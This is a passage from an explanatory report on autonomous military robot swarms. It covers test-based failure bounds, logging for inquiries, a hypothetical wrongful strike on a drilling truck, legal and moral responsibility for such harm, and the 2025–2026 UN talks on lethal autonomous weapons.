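Suppose each of the 30 swarms carries out one mission a day for ten days, making another 300 missions. At a failure rate of 1%, the force should expect three serious failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't rule out 1%.

| Test missions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 300 missions at that rate |
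|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |

To get the last figure down to 5%, the force would need about 17,500 clean test missions, which would take 19 months at thirty a day. Any important software update during that time would make the results already collected weaker evidence of how the swarm will behave.

The calculation assumes that test conditions match those of the war and that missions are independent. Probably neither assumption is exactly true. If the tests took place without jamming, the 1% bound applies only to missions without jamming. If each swarm was tested alone, the tests give no evidence about failures that start when one swarm sends bad data to another. More test missions of the same kind would lower the bound without fixing either problem.

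It matters just as much whether the tests are independent. By the same rule, Phillips and colleagues' 140 successes would put the upper bound at about 2%. But they say the flights were spread over six swarm deployments, and drones that fly together share the weather, the radio conditions and the software. If each deployment counts as one test, there were six successes, and the bound is about 39%. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two.

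A fault shared by several swarms could make them fail together. A bad map, for example, might cause no trouble for nine days and then send several swarms the wrong way on the tenth. For the same average failure rate, the chance of ten days without a failure would be higher than the formula gives, but more swarms would fail on a bad day. This is a reason to avoid updating every swarm on the same morning.

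A simulator can easily run 30,000 missions, but the results are useful only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real world. The cloakroom simulations showed the right fault but got its size wrong.

A force can sometimes be right to use a swarm with a possible failure rate of 1%. Human drivers fail too, and a late delivery is much less serious than an attack on the wrong people. The commander has to decide which failures would be serious for each task, then limit the harm from any that the tests could have missed. For example, a monitor that stops vehicles at the edge of a village is useful even if nobody knows exactly how often the route planner goes wrong.

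### What to record for an inquiry

If one of the forty rerouted vehicles hits a resident, investigators will want to know why it was on that track. The vehicle's own log may show only that it followed a valid route, so they would also need records from the air swarm, the rest of the land swarm and the headquarters:

- **Orders and limits:** the commander's exact words, any authority given in advance, every limit in force, and who approved each one and when.
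- **Versions:** the software, settings and maps on each robot, with the test results and known faults for that version.
- **Data:** what the robots sensed and which messages they sent and received, with the source and age of each report. Comparing the logs of senders and receivers would show which messages got lost.
- **Choices:** the options the software considered, how it scored them, and the losing bids if the robots held an auction.
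- **People:** what was on the officer's screen, how long the officer had to look at it, and what the officer did.
- **Interventions:** lost links, alarms, stops, overrides and transfers of control between headquarters.

The logs also need a common clock. If the air swarm's clock runs two minutes fast, the correction to a false landslide report may appear to have arrived before the vehicles turned off, even though it came too late. Phillips and colleagues set their drones' clocks by satellite at the start of each flight. A force that expects jamming should also record how far each clock may have drifted.

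A robot's own records can be wrong for the same reason the robot went wrong. A vehicle that misjudged its position will log the wrong position. The cloakroom researchers avoided this by tracking the robots with separate cameras. Even in a small room, though, the cameras had each robot's position only 79% to 90% of the time. The longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds, in which a supply vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour would travel 190 metres. Investigators would want several independent sources, such as another swarm's sensors or the headquarters' tracking data.

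If a robot is destroyed, its log may be lost. Sending full logs to headquarters would use too much radio capacity, so each robot could send a short summary of important decisions to a few neighbours and keep the full record on board. Robots should automatically preserve the data from the minutes before and after a collision, the use of a weapon or an emergency stop.

Good records would let investigators replay the decision. They could give the same software the same data and see whether it chose the village track again, then repeat the run without the false landslide report. If the vehicles now stayed on the main road, that would be strong evidence that the report caused the detour. Where the software makes random choices, as the cloakroom robots did when they picked a new direction, the log must include those choices or the replay may differ from the original.

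Even a replay might not produce a simple explanation. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that people may struggle to understand a swarm's behaviour even after the event. Investigators might reproduce the detour every time and find that it took a dozen small reactions among the robots, none of them wrong by itself. They would then also need the design and test records to see whether anyone had tried that combination before the force deployed the swarms, and who had decided that the tests were enough.

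## Who answers when a swarm causes unlawful harm?

The state whose forces carried out the attack normally answers for it, and sometimes individuals do too. Under existing law, someone who meant to harm civilians or ignored clear warnings can be held responsible much as if soldiers had done the killing. The law is less suited to an attack that nobody intended and that resulted from several decisions that each looked reasonable. A court might find nobody guilty of such an attack even if it was unlawful.

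### Two swarms and a drilling truck

Suppose one country's air force supplies the example task force with a reconnaissance swarm, and an ally supplies a strike swarm. The reconnaissance swarm watches roads and sends its reports to other swarms. The ally's officers have authorised the strike swarm to attack rocket launchers in a marked area for one hour, unless its operator stops it. (The delegation table would forbid this, because launchers usually have crews.) The joint commander has approved the plans for both swarms.

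A truck carrying a well-drilling rig drives into the area. From above, its folded mast and stacked pipes look like a rocket launcher, and the reconnaissance software reports it as one. The strike swarm's software confirms that the place and time are within its limits. The operator has 20 seconds to stop the attack, but the screen shows only a map symbol and the word "launcher". The swarm attacks and kills two drillers.

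Everyone appeared to have done their job. In tests, the reconnaissance software had made fewer mistakes than trained observers. Nobody had reported any trouble with drilling trucks, and each country's lawyers had checked the plan for their own swarm.

Killing civilians by mistake isn't automatically unlawful. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer expressing his own views, thinks a commander probably wouldn't break the law if a satellite-guided bomb went astray and hit a civilian building, because the commander aimed at a military target and reasonably relied on the guidance system. But attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Another drone could have taken a closer look at the truck within a minute, but neither plan required it, so the attack probably broke that rule, even though nobody had the job of ordering the closer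 look.

### Guilt, discipline and compensation

**Direct criminal liability** applies to people who commit a crime themselves. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Nobody in the story did this, but an officer who sent the strike swarm after people he knew to be drillers would be as guilty as if he had shot them, and the swarm's autonomy would be no defence.

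**Military discipline** has a lower threshold than prosecution for war crimes. A force can reprimand, retrain or dismiss an officer who neglected a duty, even when no international court would try the case, but the force is then judging its own people.

**State responsibility** involves compensation, not punishment. Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, makes each side in a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. Compensation requires a breach of the law, but nobody has to identify a guilty individual first.

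Under another doctrine, command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates committed, but it is uncertain whether this covers a swarm. Some philosophers think that no one could fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and users of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. He said society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't bridge.

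Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible only for what they could control or foresee.
2. Nobody can control or foresee what a sufficiently autonomous weapon will do.
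3. The weapon can't be responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless.
4. So nobody is responsible for the people it wrongly kills.
5. It is wrong to fight with weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the fifth step by appealing to respect. He says that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened. He qualifies the step with "typically" because he accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave no one responsible, so a single incident like the drilling truck would not prove his case.

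The second step is the weakest. Sparrow has in mind a machine with something like beliefs and desires, which acts on goals of its own. The reconnaissance software had no such goals and merely confused two kinds of truck. Matthias's version requires only that the machine be unpredictable, and swarms can be unpredictable even without learning, through emergent behaviour or bad data from another swarm.

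But a commander can know that a kind of mistake will happen without being able to predict each instance. The joint commander couldn't have predicted the mistake about this truck. Test results would still have shown that some of the software's reports were wrong, and the commander chose to let another swarm act on those reports. The philosopher Seumas Miller similarly argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) that leaders are morally responsible for the results if they use a weapon that they know, or should know, is dangerously unpredictable.

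That reply works well against reckless leaders but less well against careful ones. Taking a risk isn't wrong just because someone foresaw it. A surgeon who knows that one operation in a thousand goes badly is not to blame for that one if she operated well and the patient needed it. So even if the second step is false, someone may still reasonably ask who is to blame for what happened to the drillers.

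### Three replies

Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap. Citing Assaad and Williams, they point out that people make many decisions before an autonomous system reaches the battlefield, so "a chain of responsibility is always present". The chain is easy to find in the story, where engineers tested the software, officers wrote the plans, lawyers reviewed the plans, and the commander approved both the software and the plans. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to end the inquiry by blaming the machine.

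However, someone can belong to the chain without being at fault, like the mechanic who charged the drones. Hepworth and colleagues would look for accountability in the military unit as a whole, but this case involved two units from two countries, and each had followed its own procedures.

Others argue that armed forces already know how to share responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, adds that Sparrow's idea of autonomy has implausible implications for human soldiers. If nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, then either commanders never share the blame for their soldiers' crimes or no soldier is ever autonomous. Soldiers kill on behalf of a political community, and those who direct them share responsibility for how they do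 it.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He was guilty, but his superiors were also to blame for leaving him armed and on duty. Schieman compares him to a capable machine with no moral sense. A commander who knows, or should know, that a machine can't tell civilians from fighters is responsible for where it goes.

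The comparison is persuasive when those in charge had been warned. Green's superiors had several warnings, while the joint commander had none about drilling trucks. Schieman accepts that his view may sometimes treat commanders unfairly, and answers "so much the worse for fairness". That is a defensible reason to remove a commander, since nobody has a right to command, but a poor reason to send one to prison.

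Seumas Miller replies that responsibility can be collective. In his example, an analyst identifies a man as laying a bomb, and a drone operator fires because of that identification. Each is responsible for his own part, and they are jointly responsible for the death because they share an aim that neither could achieve alone.

This account fits two people on one drone crew better than it fits the two swarms. The reconnaissance staff were surveying roads for anyone who needed the data, and may not have known that the ally's swarm would use it to attack. If so, the two staffs did not share the aim of destroying that truck. Miller adds that machines can't stand in for the missing participants in a joint action, because they don't act for moral reasons and can't have duties.

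His more useful suggestion is to redesign people's jobs. An armed force can create a duty in advance, and after that somebody is responsible for failing to carry it out. The task force could require a named officer to approve every data link through which one swarm's report might lead to another's attack. Miller would even consider criminal liability for whole units when their members jointly cause a very bad outcome that they could have avoided, with heavier penalties for commanders. (He isn't defending every autonomous weapon, since he would prohibit those that no human operator can override.)

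### When nobody did anything wrong

Suppose the task force had appointed that officer, and she had approved the link only after good tests and required a second drone to confirm every report. The second drone looked at the truck from another angle and made the same mistake. All three replies would still identify people who contributed to the deaths, but none of those people would deserve punishment.

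That may be acceptable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem, and soldiers also make tragic mistakes for which nobody blames them. It depends on what is missing. Longo sets out four gaps, which he takes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci:

- Nobody can fairly be blamed.
- Nobody involved can explain the decision to others.
- Citizens get no explanation from public bodies.
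- Nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

Only the first follows from the fact that nobody did wrong. A government can still tell the drillers' families what happened, publish its findings, pay compensation and put someone in charge of preventing a repeat.

It also helps to know beforehand who will answer for the harm. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for what the machines do. A minister or general could reasonably promise to meet the victims' families, and to resign if the harm was serious enough. But accepting blame in advance doesn't make a person guilty, so it can't justify a criminal sentence.

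Sparrow's objection becomes stronger if such deaths stop being rare. A force that makes a thousand attacks with a known error rate of 1% should expect about ten mistakes. Each may look like an accident, but the commander accepted the expected total. Somebody then has to defend the decision to keep using the system, even if nobody could have prevented any particular death.

### Can a commander be guilty of what a swarm does?

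Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death over atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. According to Schieman, the precedent holds a commander responsible for what he should have known as well as what he knew.

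The main modern rules, in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, differ slightly on what a superior must have known. Under the protocol, superiors are liable if they knew of a breach or had information that should have led them to that conclusion. Under the statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known in the circumstances, which makes it harder to escape liability by not asking questions. The United States has ratified neither treaty, although Matthew Miller notes that it supports many of the protocol's provisions.

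**A subordinate's crime.** Both rules require a subordinate of the commander to have committed a crime. A swarm can't commit one because it has no intentions. Read literally, the doctrine therefore doesn't apply if the only "subordinate" is a machine. It would still apply to the people around the swarm. If an operator had recognised the drillers and deliberately let the attack go ahead, the commander could be liable for the operator's crime if he or she knew that the operator had done the same before.

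Superiors must have had **effective control**, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime. They can limit a swarm, recall it or keep it on the ground, but they can't punish it. Losing the radio link doesn't undo the choices they made before launch. The joint commander could also assign tasks to the ally's strike swarm without the power to discipline the ally's officers. A court would look at what the commander could actually do, whatever their title.

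**Knowledge.** In Green's case, the warnings concerned one man and one kind of crime. A test report showing that a swarm gets 1% of identifications wrong wouldn't warn the commander that an unlawful attack is about to happen. A report that the software had mistaken a drilling truck for a launcher two days earlier would come much closer to such a warning.

A commander's duty to prevent crimes applies fairly easily to swarms, since the commander can narrow the area or require a closer look. The duty to punish is harder to apply, and the nearest substitute is to report the incident, find the cause and stop using the faulty software until it is fixed. Under the Rome Statute, the crime must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. A poor investigation after an attack can't have caused that attack, though it might help to cause the next one.

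Matthew Miller is more optimistic. He thinks a commander who fails to take the necessary measures to prevent an autonomous weapon's wrongful use of force may be criminally liable. He compares the weapon to a faulty guided bomb. The first unexpected failure may be nobody's crime, but a commander who doesn't have it investigated and keeps using the bombs in risky places could be liable. This is a sensible view of what commanders owe civilians, but it is a doubtful account of present doctrine because it treats the weapon's failure as if it were a subordinate's crime. A prosecutor might have a better case against the commander for a crime of his own, such as knowingly continuing attacks that would hit civilians.

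Miller's argument that only the first failure is unforeseeable is also less reassuring for swarms, because thirty swarms with frequent software updates can produce many "first" failures. Successive failures involving a drilling truck, a crane and a fire engine might each look new. A defence lawyer would call them separate accidents, even though a commander should treat them as warnings of the same weakness.

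### Building a control standard on command

Miller's main proposal doesn't depend on convicting anyone. He wants to define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Designers would have to make autonomous weapons in such a way that commanders can:

- understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least where and when it operates;
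- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

He illustrates this with an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other things for tanks slightly more often than people do. A commander might use it only on stretches of road far from towns, when there is little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander might also have to mark hospitals and crowded districts as places it must not attack. If that were not enough, a person would have to supervise the weapon, and it would have to stop attacking if it lost its link to that person.

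The third requirement goes beyond most definitions of human control. If investigators can't find out why a weapon went wrong, Miller thinks commanders will probably have to restrict it severely or stop using it. For swarms, finding the cause depends on good logs, including those from the other swarms involved.

The standard is practical because it concerns things a commander can check before an operation. But Miller applies it to one weapon at a time, which is a weakness here. The commander in the story could have understood, limited and investigated each swarm and still have missed what would happen when one supplied targets to the other. For a system of swarms, the commander also has to understand and limit the connections between them.

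### Who answers for the drillers?

**The joint commander** intended no harm to civilians, and no subordinate committed a crime, so a conviction is unlikely on the original facts. But the commander alone approved both plans and was therefore best placed to ask what the swarms would do together. If nobody on the staff had considered this, the commander would have to justify that failure, which would be much harder if a similar misreport had arrived earlier and the link had stayed open. The commander might then face discipline, or prosecution under national law for neglect of duty.

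**The operators** had less choice. The reconnaissance operator was watching several swarms and had no particular reason to examine one truck. The strike operator could have stopped the attack, but had no evidence that the word "launcher" was wrong. The case would be different if the operator had ignored a video feed showing men unloading drill pipes. An operator who realised the men were civilians and chose to let the attack continue could be directly guilty of a war crime.

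**The legal advisers** each reviewed half of the arrangement. An adviser doesn't make the commander's decision, and ordinary bad advice isn't a war crime, but it can be a professional failure. An adviser who knew that the ally would attack based on the shared reports should have asked how anyone would verify those reports.

**The tester** may have tested the software well, but for a different use. Suppose the tests measured whether the software helped human analysts find vehicles. An analyst can take a second look at a false report, so a fairly high error rate may be acceptable. The same rate may be far too high when a report can lead directly to an attack. The tester would be at fault for hiding known errors or approving the software for a use that the tests hadn't covered. Otherwise, the officer who changed the use should answer for it.

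**The supplier** can't be a defendant at the International Criminal Court, which tries only individuals, but an employee who knowingly helped to commit a crime could be. Civil claims depend on national law and can be hard to win. In the United States, for example, the Supreme Court's decision in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) protects military suppliers from many claims about faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. A company that had seen its software confuse drilling trucks with launchers and kept quiet could lose that protection. It might also be liable to the buyer under its contract.

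**The ally's government** is the most obvious state to answer for the harm, because its forces launched the strike. It can't avoid responsibility just because someone else supplied the false report, since its own forces had to verify the target as far as feasible.

**The government that supplied the reconnaissance swarm** could be responsible for its own failures, such as sending out reports without saying how unreliable they were. Holding that government responsible for helping its ally is harder. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state that assists another's wrongful act is normally responsible only if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and here everyone believed that the truck was a launcher. If both states are responsible for the same unlawful act, the injured state can claim against either, but can't collect more than its full loss. The joint commander's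 role complicates this, because an officer from one country approved an attack by another country's forces.

These rules mainly govern claims between states, so they may do little for the drillers' families. Each government could blame the other, and courts in both countries might refuse to hear the case. Coalition partners should therefore agree before deployment who will investigate, who will share which records, and who will pay first while they argue over each partner's final share. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Miller cites, has proposed a broader remedy called "war torts", under which states would be held responsible for serious violations of the laws of war without proof of any individual's guilt. That would suit this case well if the attack counted as a serious violation.

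### Where the blame lands

After the attack, the easiest person to blame would be the strike operator, who is named in the log as having had a stop button and not used it. Longo calls such a person a **moral crumple zone**, a term from Madeleine Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, the person nearest the machine protects everyone further away by absorbing the blame for failures in the wider system.

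Everyone else in the story has an excuse, usually a true one. The reconnaissance staff only sent a report, and the ally's staff relied on it. The testers ran the tests they were ordered to run, the supplier met its contract, and the commander listened to the lawyers. Longo describes the same pattern among designers, quality inspectors, managers and lawmakers, each of whom can blame someone else.

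His explanation is that responsibility gets lost as a principle passes from one level of an organisation to another. A government promises that people will control its weapons. The armed force turns the promise into a procedure under which an operator can stop any attack, and designers turn the procedure into a button that works for 20 seconds. Each level can show that it did what the level above required, but the operator, who is formally in control, has no picture of the truck.

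Longo cites four conditions for effective oversight, from work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The operator had the power but not the information. An inquiry applying this test would probably clear the operator and ask who designed the screen, who accepted it and who decided that 20 seconds was enough.

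Longo doesn't measure how often armed forces blame the wrong person, and investigators shouldn't assume that the operator is always innocent. An operator who had clear information and enough time to act but was looking at a phone has failed at the job.

Longo suggests spreading responsibility more fairly by matching it to each person's ability and authority. Engineers would answer for whether the screen shows uncertainty accurately, and operators for watching the swarm and deciding when to intervene. Commanders would answer for the objectives and the acceptable risk, and the organisation for training and procedures.

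That is a better starting point than blaming whoever is nearest, but a list of roles can leave out the connection that killed the drillers. Two organisations could each complete such a list and still have nobody responsible for what passes between their swarms. In the example force, the joint commander should hold that responsibility until he or she assigns it to a named officer. The officer needs the power to cut the link, because without it he or she would be another crumple zone.

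## What do present laws and policies require?

No treaty in force deals specifically with robot swarms or autonomous weapons, so the ordinary law of war governs them. That law forbids some uses of a swarm outright. But its drafters had human attackers in mind, and several of its rules are hard to apply when one order activates a hundred machines. National policies add conditions. In November 2026, states agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

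### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I. States that have not joined it, such as the United States, accept the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

**Distinction** means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. In case of doubt, the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian. A swarm can hide that doubt, because an officer who sees matching reports from several drones may think the identification is certain. Suppose three drones see someone carrying a long object in bad light, and each drone's software misidentifies one person in five in those conditions. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about the same person less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.8%). But drones running the same software and viewing the same scene will tend to make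 the same mistake, so the true figure could be close to 20%.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how far a blast will reach, but whether the harm is excessive is a value judgement. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions assigns the duty to make that judgement to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

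Reassigning robots in flight can leave nobody making that judgement. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a radar by a drone with a small warhead, knowing that a family lives nearby. The drone fails, and the software sends the closest replacement, whose warhead is large enough to destroy the family's house. The officer weighed only the harm from the first drone. To cover the replacement, either the officer would have to assess the most destructive drone the software may choose, or the software would have to request approval again before each swap.

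The rules on **precautions** include a duty to verify targets and a duty to reduce harm to civilians. The attack on the drilling truck probably broke the duty to verify. Swarms probably make both duties more demanding, because the duties require what is feasible with the means available, and a commander may have spare drones overhead.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. It is unclear what "apparent" means for a swarm. A drone's camera might record children entering a building while no person is watching and the software fails to recognise them. A government could say that nothing had become apparent to anyone. Accepting that argument would give forces a reason not to look, so a court might well ask why nobody had arranged for the swarm to report what it recorded.

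### One order, one attack?

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but it has no rule for counting them. Suppose an officer orders a swarm to destroy ten rocket launchers spread across a district. Nine are in empty fields, and the tenth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill 20 civilians. If the order is one attack, the officer weighs 20 deaths against ten launchers and might conclude that it is lawful. If each strike is a separate attack, the officer weighs the same 20 deaths against a single launcher, and they are much more likely to be excessive.

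When Britain and Australia ratified the protocol, both declared that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts. That favours counting the order as one attack. Another rule, which forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective, suggests the opposite. A swarm that picks out each launcher isn't quite doing that, so the rule doesn't settle the question.

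When launchers are this far apart, the more defensible reading is probably that each needs its own proportionality judgement, particularly if the swarm finds them at different times. Otherwise a commander could make a disproportionate strike look proportionate by adding enough targets with low risk to civilians to the same order. But if an officer has identified one radar and sends 18 drones against it, there is little reason to count that as 18 attacks.

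### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. This requirement binds Britain, Australia and China as parties to the protocol. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policies.

Reviewers of a swarm first have to decide whether the weapon is one drone, the whole swarm or several connected swarms. A reconnaissance swarm carries no weapons, so it might not be reviewed at all, even if its reports later lead another swarm to attack. The term "method of warfare" is broad enough to cover this use of two swarms together, but a state that reviews each product as it buys it could easily miss it.

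A draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) points to a way of dealing with this. The *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. On that wording, a reconnaissance swarm and a strike swarm that exchange targets automatically might count as one weapon system. Nothing in the text suggests that the experts had this case particularly in mind, and a government could reply that swarms from two countries are not integrated.

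A legal review applies to the version of a system that the lawyers examined, so software updates raise the question of when to review it again. The December draft called for states to review any modification that significantly changes how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. The experts couldn't agree on this. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the American delegate listed "when and how" to review modifications among the issues that needed more time, according to an automatic transcript. France named legal reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the agreed text. For now, each state decides whether a new map or a new target-recognition model calls for another review.

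### National and allied policies

The best-known national policy is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. As issued in January 2023, it required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It did not require a person to approve each attack. Systems also had to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they could not, they had to stop or get further input from an operator.

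The directive required senior review of most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had to approve at each stage. Some systems were exempt, such as supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. Planners should check for later amendments, because the department has reorganised much of its work on autonomous systems since 2023.

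Requiring "appropriate" human judgement gives a swarm commander little guidance. The American government has long argued that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and how it is used. That is reasonable for a defensive gun and a delivery robot, but it doesn't settle whether an officer who sets limits for six swarms in the morning has exercised enough judgement over an attack in the afternoon.

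In a 2022 statement on the ethics of military AI, the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's principles for using AI, adopted in 2021, include "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An allied air swarm would therefore need a way to be stopped, though the principles don't specify who in a coalition must have that control.

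In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described control as a process. The process begins with the legal framework and design, continues through testing, training and limits on use, and ends with a review after the operation. This approach suits swarms better than a test of one operator's control at one moment, because many of the decisions are made earlier. But like the separate legal checks in the drilling-truck case, it can miss exchanges between two swarms.

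China's 2022 paper for the same talks divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, work without human intervention throughout the task, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the category is very narrow. It would exclude a swarm with a working recall command, no matter how little its officers knew about its targets.

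None of these policies sets a separate standard for swarms. All of them would let a commander delegate a great deal, and it is easier to comply with them by writing a procedure than by proving that an officer understood what thirty swarms were doing.

### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

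Swarms have received little attention there. The chair wrote in the summary of a 2016 meeting that it was unclear how people could keep meaningful control over force used by swarms of autonomous weapons. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reported in 2020 that delegates had discussed swarms only "marginally". The word "swarm" does not appear in the December 2025 draft.

Several provisions of the GGE on LAWS draft would affect swarms. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons comply with the law. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a system may carry out autonomously. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and either people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should be able to disable itself.

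The limit on engagements can be strict or loose, depending on how people count them. A limit of ten per swarm would allow the example task force, with its thirty swarms, 300 engagements. The rule on mission parameters is similarly unclear, because moving ten armed drones from one swarm to another could count as changing a parameter or as carrying out the plan.

Delegates also disagreed about whether human control is already a legal duty. Earlier drafts referred to human control in the section on existing law. The chair then moved the reference to the section on rules specific to autonomous weapons, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that the draft called for human control but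 did not make clear that weapons without it were prohibited.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after changes that several states regretted. According to the United Nations transcript, the Austrian delegate said that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. France noted that the report lacked, among other things, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Delegates now spoke of "control and human judgment", which Italy described as something people exercise "directly or indirectly".

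An officer who sets limits for a swarm and then loses contact could claim to have exercised indirect control. Türkiye wanted to preserve that interpretation of the text. Its delegate said at the 4 September session that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

The chair's explanation of the definition that day matters more for swarms than most of the debate about control. He distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attack's planners have identified, from a category of targets within which the system chooses for itself. The definition covers systems that choose within a category. This implies that it covers a swarm searching a district for "tanks" but may not cover one attacking a single column of tanks that an officer has identified. The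 chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, so a swarm that can choose its own targets might still be covered when it attacks the identified column.

### Two years to elaborate an instrument

The November review conference had to decide what to do with this text. Support for negotiating had grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that in September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, more than 70 were ready, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups.

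In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the subject. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted by the Turkish broadcaster A News, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The convention has fewer parties than that. But Assembly resolutions don't bind states as a treaty does, and a vote for "an instrument" isn't necessarily a vote for a binding one.

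The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November before the parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

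Nearly 100 states had pushed for a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Austria argued in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments.

The United States, Russia and Israel were the main opponents of a binding commitment, as ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) also reports. Russia's delegate had explained its opposition in September, saying that existing law already applies in full, that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. He wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. The American delegate was less categorical, praising the agreed text and asking for more work on how existing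 law applies, with states exchanging information about their practice.

Other states took positions in between. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported further rules and a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain called for a new mandate with broad support but did not ask for a binding treaty in its September statement. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, but it was willing to compromise.

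The Russian argument has some merit, since a law that forbids attacks on civilians still applies when a machine carries them out. But the same general rules don't specify how to count a swarm's attacks or when to repeat a review, and a coalition won't get a common standard if each state decides for itself. The strongest reason to include the reluctant states in a treaty is that they own or are developing many of the weapons, and the treaty would not bind them unless they joined it.

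Campaigners called the outcome "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Both judgements are fair, because the group has a deadline and a text to start from, but two years of work could end in a document that no state is obliged to follow.

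### What the Red Cross would prohibit

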